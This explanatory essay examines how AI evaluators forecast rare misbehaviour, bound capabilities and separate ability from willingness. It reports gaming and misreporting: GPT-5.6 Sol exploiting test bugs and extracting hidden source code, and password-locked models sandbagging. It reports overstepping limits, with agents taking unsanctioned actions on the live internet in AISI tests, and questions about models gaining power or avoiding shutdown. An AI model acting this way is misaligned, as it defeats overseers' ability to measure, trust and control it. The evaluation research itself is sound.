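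Nobody has yet shown that the questions measure the traits they are meant to measure. One language model wrote each question to fit a target range of trait levels, and another estimated the range without seeing the target. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of questions and were within one level of each other at both ends for 83.2%. The rate of exact matches ranged from 6.2% for psychopathy to 62.1% for cooperativeness. Since both ranges come from language models, their agreement shows that the scoring guides are fairly consistent but not that the ranges are right.

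The battery also comes with no trait estimates for any AI system. It consists of written questions with fixed choices, and the paper leaves agents that act over many steps to later work. Each question's target range extends to one end of the scale, so a single question can detect too much of a trait or too little, but not both. Researchers need several questions to identify a middle range.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see in a test

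AISI could measure Astra's rate because the attacks were common in its simulation. Many dangerous behaviours would be far rarer. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 300 failures in 100,000 uses. Running 100,000 tests would give a more precise estimate, but a popular model may handle billions of queries a day.

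*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a model will misbehave on a given query, which it calls the "elicitation probability". This gives more information than asking the query once, which shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. One way to estimate the probability is to ask the same query many times and count the bad answers. Another, which takes less computation, is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. Both methods can show that a query that has not yet produced a bad answer is riskier than others.

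Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues study how the top of the range grows with the number of queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. They found that it approximately follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where *C* and *k* are positive constants. Taking logarithms again turns this into a straight line:

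$$-\ln(-\ln Q(n)) = k\ln n - \ln C$$

The method fits a line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extends it to the number of queries expected after release. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line. It shows that the highest values of many different distributions follow one of a few standard patterns.

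In an invented example, one query in 100 has more than a 0.03% chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has more than a 1.8% chance. If *Q* is this threshold probability, −ln *Q* falls from 8 to 4, so each tenfold increase in queries halves it.

| Number of queries | −ln *Q* | Elicitation probability of about the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 1.8% |
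| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would probably have seen nothing wrong. The forecast is that 100,000 queries will include one that works more than a third of the time.

The same line also gives the share of queries that exceed a chosen level of risk, and the chance of at least one bad answer across all queries. That chance can be high even if each query carries little risk. If 100,000 queries each have a 0.01% chance of a bad answer, at least one bad answer is almost certain.

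To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of up to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query came within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, 86% did. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

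The average error was a factor of about 50. Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. These errors mostly concern tiny probabilities, and the average errors were all below 0.02 when measured as plain differences in probability.

Jones and colleagues also forecast choices that a model might make without a hostile user. They wrote 100,000 standing instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it to choose between two options in questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying important information elsewhere. Forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The error was 0.14 on questions where no instruction in the test sample had made the bad option more likely than the good one,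 which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does in a long task.

An estimate this accurate is enough to warn a developer that a behaviour missing from its tests will probably appear after release. The company choosing a monitor needed a more accurate one, because it had to know the rate of network attacks to within a factor of two.

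### Does tested behaviour carry over to use?

Jones and colleagues assume that the queries after release come from the same source as the test queries and differ only in number. They did not study what happens when the kinds of queries change. The strongest objection to behavioural estimates is that these will change, because users find new ways to use a model and attackers adapt to its defences.

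A model may also notice that it is in a test. AISI named this as the main limitation of its results on Astra. The error could go in either direction, since a model might behave better if it expects to be watched, or worse if it thinks the targets aren't real. In September OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

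One reply is that similar behaviour has already occurred outside a simulation. In July 2026, AISI compared seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of these runs, most with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and some with Sol. The software developer Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical paper, which lists 19 separate instances. None succeeded, and AISI knew of no resulting harm.

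These events show that a model can act this way on the real internet, but they are poor evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use. The agents were carrying out an attack exercise. OpenAI notes that AISI had turned off Sol's cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access to download tools, without telling them how they could and couldn't use it. AISI was also unsure how far the models recognised that they were dealing with real people. If they took the whole internet to be part of the exercise, their behaviour is weaker evidence of what they would do when they know that the targets are real.

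Another reply is to draw the test situations from real use. Jones and colleagues suggest sampling past queries or releasing the model to a small group first. Developers can then keep measuring elicitation probabilities after the full release and update the forecast as the mix of queries changes. They can also measure behaviour in each kind of situation and weight the results by how common each kind has become, as in the comparison of models A and B. This works well for a chatbot whose users change slowly, but less well for a new kind of agent, because past use contains no examples of the situations the agent will create.

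Supporters of behavioural estimates can also point out that capability estimates, too, depend on test results carrying over to the real world. Zero Energy had no human defenders, cloud services or ordinary users, so a model that took control of it every time might still fail against a real company. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats capability scores as facts and behavioural scores as guesses, but it doesn't refute Shevlane and colleagues' point that good behaviour is much harder to prove than an ability.

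But a developer may not need the exact rate. Suppose it can tolerate 100 harmful actions in 100,000 uses. If it estimates 10 from its tests, the rate in use could be ten times the estimate without exceeding that limit. If it estimates 80, an increase of more than a quarter would exceed it. Evaluators can therefore report how much worse the model would have to behave in use than in testing to change their conclusion, and look for evidence of shifts that large.

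That margin is much easier to estimate for accidents and unprompted behaviour than for deliberate misuse, because an attacker who finds a query that works will send it repeatedly. In the invented forecast, the riskiest of 100,000 queries produces a harmful answer 37% of the time. Ordinary users might send it once, but an attacker who knew about it could send it ten times and have a 99% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

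## Can testing show that a model cannot do something?

Completing an attack once shows that a model is capable of it. A hundred failed attempts are harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have found a way to bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capability but not upper bounds.

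Their main reason is that testers have no principled way to tell when they have seen a model's best performance. Further training, a new harness or a new way of working with the model could turn a failure into a success. A model that falls just short on each part of an attack could also make up the difference itself, using material it reads during the task, so a series of near misses is poor evidence that it cannot carry out the whole attack.

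Barnett and Thiergart concede that when the danger is a person with bad intentions, testers only have to find everything that person could get out of the model, rather than everything it could do. It is therefore enough for testers to be better at elicitation than the attacker. This doesn't help with a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester discovered.

A model can fail a test because of bad luck or a badly chosen configuration. Testers can deal with luck by making more attempts, but repeating the test in one configuration doesn't show how the model would perform in others.

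### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model fails all of *n* independent attempts in one configuration. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of this is (1 − *p*)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If the true rate were any higher, a run of *n* failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

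| Failed attempts in testing | Upper limit on success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3.0% |

Ten failures therefore don't rule out that an attacker with ten attempts would almost always succeed. To show that the attacker's overall chance is below 5%, testers need about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker can make, or 584 for ten attempts.

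These limits apply only to the configuration that the testers used. Suppose they spread 100 attempts evenly over 20 configurations, and all of them fail. The limit on the average success rate is still 3%, but the limit for each configuration, based on only five failures, is 45%, so one of them could work nearly half the time.

Testers could try to get around this by testing a random sample of the methods that attackers are known to use. If 100 methods all failed every time, testers could estimate that at most about 3% of such methods work reliably. But attackers don't choose at random. Once one publishes a method that works, others copy it, so a rare method can quickly become the most common. The sample would also miss any new methods.

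### A retest of GPT-4 Turbo

Barnett and Thiergart's main example of a missed ability involves CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models that Meta released in 2024. In some of the tests, a model had to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets input spill into memory it shouldn't reach. The models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

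Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically difficult. It gave the model a program's whole source code and allowed it to reply only with an answer, without any reasoning and without running the program. They built a harness called Naptime, which gave the model room to reason, a code browser, a debugger, a way to run Python scripts and an automatic check of its solutions. GPT-4 Turbo then got these average scores on the buffer overflow tests:

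| Setup | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Barnett and Thiergart report this as a rise from 5% of the flaws to 71% and then 100%, but these figures are average scores that include partial credit, not shares of flaws exploited. The 5% is Meta's figure for the original prompt.

The correction strengthens the example. With the original prompt, every solution in the rerun was partial, and a model could earn half marks just by producing an input of the right length. Glazunov and Brand expected scores to level off at around 0.50 however many attempts they allowed. For a single challenge, 20 attempts without a full solution give an upper limit of about 14% on the success rate. With Naptime, the same model reached a full score within ten attempts. Further attempts with the original prompt would have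 made testers more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Very small changes could also affect scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, scored 0.26 with Naptime and 20 attempts. Adding a one-sentence instruction to find and exploit a flaw raised its score to as much as 0.72.

The retest also showed that a success can mislead, so it establishes a lower bound only after someone has checked how the model succeeded. In another group of tests, the model had to crash a program by corrupting its memory, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some of the programs had an unintended and much easier way to crash. When they removed it, the score fell to 0.55.

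### Gains without expensive retraining

Naptime is one example of a much wider pattern. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways of improving a finished model, such as better prompts, tools, harnesses and methods of choosing between several answers. To compare gains on different tests, they converted each one into a "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with an amount of computing *C* does as well after the improvement as an unimproved model trained with *C′*, then

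$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Toolformer, for example, was a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several tests of facts and arithmetic, although training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing. The gain was therefore at least 20, and the extra training took about 0.1% of the original computing. Most of the improvements in the review had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically took less than 1% of the original computing. Many people without the money to build a leading model could therefore still improve one in these ways.

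Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. Most of the gains are also limited to certain kinds of task. Researchers tend to publish improvements that work, so a review of published ones probably overstates what a typical attempt would achieve.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because developers train current models to reason step by step and use tools, so testers get many of the old gains without any effort. But the configuration still matters a great deal in 2026, as GPT-6 Astra's results under two harnesses showed. A better harness or a larger budget can reveal a lot more capability or very little, and testers often can't tell which in advance.

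### Hiding a skill and trying to recover it

To find out how often testers miss an ability, researchers need models that they know have it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do well on a task when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password. In the AISI-led study *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried further methods on larger models. Two of their models had hidden skills, one on many tasks and the other only on computer security puzzles.

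| Study | Method | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Training on one good demonstration | Often most of the hidden skill, on tasks with long answers |
| | Training on a few hundred good demonstrations | Most of the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions |
| | Training on a weaker model's demonstrations | Part of it, often far below the hidden level |
| | Reinforcement learning | Most of it in coding, much less in mathematics |
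| Taylor and colleagues | New prompts | Small and unreliable gains |
| | Training the model not to refuse | Nothing |
| | Training on a different task | Useful for the model that hid many skills, not for the other |
| | Training on one correct demonstration of the same task | All of it, in both models |

Evaluators often test versions of a model without refusal training to get closer to its maximum capability. This removes one reason for a low score, but training against refusals did not reveal a skill that the model hid without refusing.

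Good demonstrations worked best, but someone has to be able to produce them. The weaker model's demonstrations fell short no matter how many Greenblatt and colleagues used. They noted that this weakened Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had relied on training with demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The problem is worse if a model is better than any available teacher. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that discovers a new type of security flaw, for which nobody has a demonstration to train on.

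Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model produces answers, a person or a program grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. This works only if the model occasionally produces a good answer to reward. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds of 640 answers each, or 32,000 in total. If a model with a hidden skill gave a good answer only once in a million tries, it would have about a 3% chance of giving even one in that many answers.

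Training can also add skill that the model didn't have. In Taylor and colleagues' study, the model that hid its skill on security puzzles improved by 13 percentage points with the password but by about 35 after training on one demonstration. On noughts and crosses, most models came close to a perfect score after training because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. A score measured after training is a fair estimate of what an attacker could get from the model if they can train it, but it is too high for an attacker who can't.

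These experiments help to decide how much a failed test should count. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let *d* be the chance that the test would reveal the ability if it were there. After a failed test, the probability that the model has it is

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}$$

If the probability π that a model has an ability is 50% before testing, failing a test that would reveal the ability 30% of the time (*d* = 30%) lowers that probability only to 41%. Failing a test that would reveal it 95% of the time lowers it to about 5%. Failure is therefore always some evidence of inability, and Barnett and Thiergart are right only that it can be weak evidence when nobody knows *d*.

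So far, *d* is very uncertain. Training on one correct demonstration worked on both of Taylor and colleagues' models with hidden skills, but two successes out of two are compatible with a true recovery rate as low as 22% (0.05^(1/2)). To be 95% confident that a method recovers at least 95% of hidden skills, researchers would need 59 successes in a row on independent examples. Taylor and colleagues made both models from the same original model, and they warn that skills hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than skills hidden for other reasons. In a toy experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models that learned to hide skills from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models that learned to hide them later.

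### Bounds with conditions attached

A developer needs to know what could happen in its own deployment, and rarely needs to know the most a model could do with any tools and any amount of training. Some restrictions in a deployment, such as a lack of tools or a cap on attempts, limit what the model can do regardless of how well testers elicit its abilities. These limits hold only while the restrictions work, so the developer has to test the restrictions as well as the model.

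A developer can also look for a step that every attack must include. The whole attack can't be more likely to succeed than that step, so if the model has at most a 3% chance of completing the step, it has at most a 3% chance of completing the attack. Testing one step many times takes far fewer resources than running complete attacks. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) accept this reasoning in *Declare and Justify* but stress that the step must be necessary. Designers can easily overlook another route, as the unintended way to crash programs in the memory tests shows.

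Using testers stronger than the attackers is a good approach if they are in fact stronger. Developers can give testers advantages that the public lacks, such as access to a version without safeguards and the ability to train it further. But attackers have more time. Three testers working full-time for a week put in 120 hours, while a thousand hobbyists who spend five hours each put in 5,000 and can share what they learn. The testers would have to achieve about 42 times as much per hour to match them. If the weights are public or stolen, attackers can also train the model, and the testers lose their main advantage.

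Safety margins help with small errors. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers take precautions well before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous, but it is hard to know how large the buffer should be. If an improvement can help a model as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute, a developer might take precautions at a twentieth of the dangerous level. But two improvements that each match a 5-fold increase would together match a 25-fold increase if their effects multiplied, and Davidson and colleagues say nobody knows how such gains combine. A margin on the test score would have needed to be enormous to cover GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 0.02 to 1.00.

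Some developers base the margin on simpler skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that both could appear at the same time, for example because of a better harness. A more promising way to create a margin is to help the model during the test by giving it hints or completing the first steps for it. If it still fails, a slightly better prompt is unlikely to make it succeed. If the hints make it succeed, the testers learn which part it was missing.

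A score that stops rising as testers add more attempts may show the limit of one setup rather than the limit of the model. In the corrected memory tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with the original prompt after both 10 and 20 attempts, but reached 0.55 with Naptime. More recently, Astra scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort. Its best score under the Standard harness was 62.7%, and the last two increases in reasoning effort added 4.5 and 3.4 points, which on their own would have suggested a limit not far above that score. A plateau is better evidence of a model's limit if several teams using very different methods all stop improving at about the same level.

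Repeat testing helps only while the developer can still restrict the model after a bad result. Barnett and Thiergart add that a dangerous model acting on its own might cause harm during training or while its developer uses it internally, before anyone has finished testing it.

### Human attackers and models acting alone

The case for upper bounds is strongest for amateurs who use a model on a developer's own servers. The developer can limit these users' attempts, give its testers better access than the users have, and test again when a new method appears. This doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability, but it can support a claim about what these users will be able to do over the next few months. Many actual tests fall short of this standard. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart say that such a claim could be justified in principle if testers know all the routes attackers would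 find, use suitable test tasks and elicit the model's abilities well enough.

The same claim is much weaker for a state, especially one that has stolen the weights. Outsiders don't know how skilled its specialists are, so they can't show that the testers are better. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a state may have little reason to make the effort if its own people can already do what the model does. It has more reason if the model is better than people or allows attacks on a much larger scale.

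When a model acts alone, testers have no human opponent whose efforts they can try to exceed. The model may find a route that nobody considered, or manage without a skill that the testers thought was necessary. Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could currently justify claiming that they had drawn out everything such a model could do. Limits on the model's tools and access give a firmer upper bound on what it could do than its test scores, though a more capable model is more likely to get around those limits.

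The argument is less convincing for very weak models. Nobody seriously thinks that GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, could take over a company's network by itself. That confidence comes from years of many people trying many methods on it and similar models. A new model has no such history, so upper bounds on its capabilities are least certain around its release, when developers most need them.

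### Settling a particular claim

Suppose a developer claims that, until the end of the year, no amateur using its hosted model will have more than a 5% chance of breaking into a certain kind of network. The claim would be false if testers limited to an amateur's tools, skills and number of attempts found a method that worked more than 5% of the time. One verified break-in wouldn't be enough to refute it, because things with a 5% chance sometimes happen.

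To support the claim that a model cannot do something, testers would first have to show that their methods reliably recover hidden skills, ideally in 59 or more independent examples with no failures. An outside team with better access than any amateur, and a reward for succeeding, would then have to try methods of its own choosing and fail to bring out the skill. The developer would also have to show that users can't get around its limits on attempts.

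Those limits largely determine whether testers can afford to test the claim. If each user can make 1,000 attempts, testers need about 58,400 failures in a row for each configuration they want to rule out. That would cost about $9.8 million at $168 per run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest simulated network. If the developer limits each user to ten attempts, testers need 584 failures in a row, which would cost about $98,000.

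## Can ability be separated from willingness?

A run of 584 failures shows little about a model's skill if the model wasn't trying. Suppose it tries in a share *t* of its runs and succeeds in a share *k* of the runs in which it tries. Its success rate is then

$$s = t \times k$$

A score of 30% could come from a mediocre attacker that always tries and succeeds three times in ten, or from an excellent one that usually refuses, trying only three times in ten but succeeding each time. To measure capability separately from propensity, testers have to distinguish how often a model tries from how often it succeeds when it tries, so they need to know what it means for a model to try.

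### Success on condition of trying

Burden wants evaluators to measure underlying abilities instead of raw scores. He compares this aim with Harding and Sharadin's 2024 account of model capabilities. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it would reliably succeed when it tried. The conditions include the prompt, the tools and the method of choosing each next word.

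In this sense, a model tries to do a task if aiming at that task is the best explanation of its output. It doesn't need to have wishes or intentions. Testers can check whether a model is trying by changing the question. If a model is adding when it answers 75 to "48 + 27", it should answer 76 to "49 + 27" and 75 to "the sum of 48 and 27". A model told to answer 75 to everything would fail the first check and pass the second. The same method can expose a model that has memorised the answers to a test, because it will do badly on new questions of the same kind.

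A wrong answer can still come from an attempt at the right one. For example, a model that gives 65 for 48 + 27 and 66 for 49 + 27 is probably adding the digits without carrying the 1.

To apply the account, testers run many questions under several sets of conditions and discard every output that wasn't an attempt. The model has the capability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds in the attempts that remain. This gives clear answers in three common cases:

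- A refusal isn't an attempt, so it doesn't count against the model's ability. Refusal training mostly lowers *t* and leaves *k* alone.
- A poor prompt can lower either number. Adding a few worked examples helps mainly by showing the model which task to attempt, which raises *t*. Asking it to reason step by step raises *k*.
- Further training produces a different model, because the account identifies a model by its architecture and weights. But if a very small amount of training is enough for success, the original model probably had the ability already. The skill-recovery experiments, in which one demonstration could restore a hidden skill, fit this well.

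The conditional account differs from the definition by maximum used so far, which takes the highest *s* that any permitted configuration reaches. Suppose a model refuses nine times in ten whatever anybody does, and succeeds whenever it tries. Its maximum is 10% for a single run, but its ability is near-perfect under the conditional account. A user who can ask 30 times has a 96% chance of at least one success if the refusals are independent, so the conditional account gives the better warning here.

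Discarding runs has a cost, though. Suppose that in 100 runs a model succeeds 40 times, tries and fails 20 times, and refuses 40 times. It succeeds in 67% of its attempts. If it tends to refuse the harder tasks, 67% is too high for the whole set. Had it tried every time, its success rate could have been anywhere from 40%, if it would have failed all the tasks it refused, to 80%, if it would have solved them all. In general,

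$$s \le \text{success rate if it always tried} \le s + (1 - t)$$

so the width of the range equals the share of runs without an attempt. (This leaves out sampling error, which widens it further.)

### The person who cannot choose

Philosophers have argued over this idea for much longer than evaluators have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses a version of the conditional analysis in which a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace the analysis to David Hume in 1748 and G. E. Moore in 1912, who used it to defend free will. Many analytic philosophers accepted it until John Austin and Keith Lehrer criticised it in the 1960s.

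Lehrer imagines being offered a bowl of sweets that includes small round red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would succeed, since nothing is wrong with his hand. But he can't bring himself to choose it, and so he is "utterly unable to touch one". The conditional analysis implies that he is able to take one, but most people would say he isn't.

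Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse so thoroughly that no prompt ever gets it to attempt an attack. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Whether it is able to attack is the same question Lehrer raised. Smith remarked that analysts can rarely establish a true psychological incapacity, but that such an incapacity would remove a capability, which suggests he would have sided with Lehrer.

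One response to Lehrer's objection is to ask whether the model could get the same result through a different action. A model that never tries to write attack software might still produce some while trying to fix a faulty program. This question is useful to testers because it leads them to look for indirect routes. It doesn't fully answer the objection, since the model must also be able to try the other action.

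Christopher Peacocke repairs the account by requiring the possibility of trying to be "close", meaning that we can't reasonably rely on its not happening. He compares two train carriages that toxic fumes haven't entered. One is insulated, and in the other some luggage happens to block the way. The fumes are a close possibility only in the second. A model's refusals can be dependable, like the insulation, or a matter of luck, like the luggage. Competitors have found so many ways around the guardrails of AI products that nobody can reasonably rely on those products to refuse.

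One objection in the encyclopedia is that an aversion may be a passing mood. A person in that mood can't take a red sweet now, but because the mood could lift at any moment, her trying is a close possibility, and Peacocke would have to call her able. This is a fair objection to a definition of the everyday word "able". For assessing risk, however, the result is useful, because a refusal that may soon lapse gives little protection. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) argues that newer theories, which treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, face some of the same problems.

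Another distinction from the same literature, between general and specific ability, resolves much of the disagreement about refusing models. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racket and ball has both the general and the specific ability to serve. If she is miles from a court without a racket, she has only the general ability. A model trained to refuse usually has the general ability to do what it refuses, but whether it has the specific ability depends on the deployment. It lacks the specific ability on a developer's servers if nobody can get around the refusals, but has it once a thief takes the weights and removes them. An evaluator asked whether a model can attack a network therefore has to say which deployment the answer is about.

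A good golfer who tries to make an easy putt and misses was still able to make it. Anthony Kenny's hopeless darts player hits the bull once in his life and still lacks the ability to hit it. Both examples show why the conditional account requires reliable success. But an evaluator of dangerous actions can't ignore lucky successes, because a lucky break-in does the same damage as a skilful one. The evaluator needs the success rate and the number of attempts, whether or not a rate of one in a thousand counts as an ability.

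### Competence and performance

Psychologists face a similar problem with infants and animals, because neither can explain why they failed a test. They separate competence, what a creature knows or can work out, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics. When a native speaker says "I swimmed yesterday", listeners assume that she knows the past tense and made a slip.

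Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, mainly those that recognise images. He gives one case in which a fairer test revealed a hidden competence and another in which it confirmed that the competence was missing. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed babies objects that seemed to float, the babies stared for longer, as if surprised. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuitable, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. This failure is better evidence of a missing ability than his failure to speak, because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract.

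Firestone recommends three ways to compare people and machines fairly. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For example, an image-recognition program often has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can answer in their own words. A researcher could give people the same list before concluding that the two recognise images differently.

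Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, extend the argument to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, which avoids any claim about what a model "knows". Performance doesn't always reflect competence, since a student can succeed without it by cheating or fail despite having it because of panic. Lack of motivation can also hide competence. An animal may fail to wipe a mark off its face in front of a mirror because it doesn't recognise itself, or because it doesn't care about the mark.

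One of their examples shows how much an unfair comparison can affect the results. Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled the grammar of sentences with nested clauses better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

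It is less clear how far testers should go in removing obstacles. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at puzzles about patterns of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a programming tool. Millière and Rathkopf sympathise with this reply. But a tester who supplies a tool for every part of a task that a model does badly will end up measuring the tools. Testers have to state which conditions they treat as "ideal", and those who disagree about whether counting is part of the puzzle will choose different conditions.

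### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, cheating complicated METR's attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

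The horizon depends on what happens to those runs. Each treatment amounts to a guess about how the model would have done without cheating:

| Cheating runs | 50% time horizon | Implied guess about honest attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | All would have failed |
| Dropped | 71 hours | They would have gone about as well as other runs on similar tasks |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | All would have succeeded |

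Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Sol therefore looks either ordinary for its time or far ahead of every other model, depending on how testers treat cheating.

The invented model with 40 successes, 20 honest failures and 40 runs without an attempt illustrates how the gap gets so wide. Suppose all 100 runs were on 16-hour tasks, and the last 40 were cheating instead of refusals. The success rate is 40% if the cheating runs count as failures, 67% if they are excluded and 80% if they count as successes. If each halving of task length multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, as it roughly did for Claude Opus 4.5, the corresponding time horizons are 8, 52 and 171 hours. Because success falls slowly as tasks get longer,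 a difference of 40 percentage points in the success rate becomes a 21-fold difference in the time horizon.

A tendency to cheat changes the ability estimate even if the model's engineering skill stays the same. Each cheating run also replaces an honest one that would have been informative. When METR dropped the cheating runs, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR believes that the harness prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so rewording an instruction could by itself change the estimated time horizon.

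METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. It is too high if METR missed any cheating, because an undetected cheat counts as an honest success, and too low if Sol could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. The 71-hour figure has an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR already distrusted its tasks for measurements above 16 hours, and both higher figures are far above that.

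In assessing risk, METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgment is reasonable, but a trend is a poor guide to whether a particular model has departed from it. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

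The cheating runs are also evidence of some abilities, since extracting hidden source code takes skill. They show that Sol could get around technical restrictions, but they don't show whether it can do two weeks of honest engineering.

METR concentrated on capability because it thinks today's models' lack of ability does more than their good behaviour to limit the risk of losing control of them. It expects behaviour to matter more as models improve. It found Sol's open misconduct somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If future models showed much less misconduct, METR would have to ask whether they behaved better or had become harder to catch.

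### When a failure isn't an honest failure

A tester can see which runs ended in refusal or detected cheating, but may not notice when a model underperforms on purpose. The tester will then count the run as a genuine attempt, so the estimate of *k* will be too low and the range of possible abilities too narrow. In the example with 100 runs, the range was 40% to 80%. If 10 of the 20 apparent failures were deliberate, the upper limit should be 90%. If the tester can't rule out that all 20 were deliberate, it should be 100%.

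Models may also act differently when they recognise a test, so the share of runs in which they try may change after release.

### Does the distinction fail?

One answer is that the two can't be fully separated. Testers observe only what the model does, and must infer both its ability and how hard it tried from the same behaviour. In a long task, the two are hard to tell apart even in principle. An agent that gives up after an hour, or never checks its work, may lack persistence or skill, and training it to persist would raise its score either way. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which makes it less likely to succeed at persuasion. Anyone who says it "could" persuade people if it were more manipulative is describing a somewhat different system.

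The other answer is that evaluators need only state the conditions in full to separate ability from willingness. Sol's three figures seem to contradict each other because they share a name, but each has a definite meaning for the same set of runs once METR says how it counts cheating. The rules on refusals and exploits belong with the other conditions that Carro and colleagues expect evaluators to report. Experiments can sometimes separate ability from willingness as well. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, the model's willingness changed but its skill stayed about the same.

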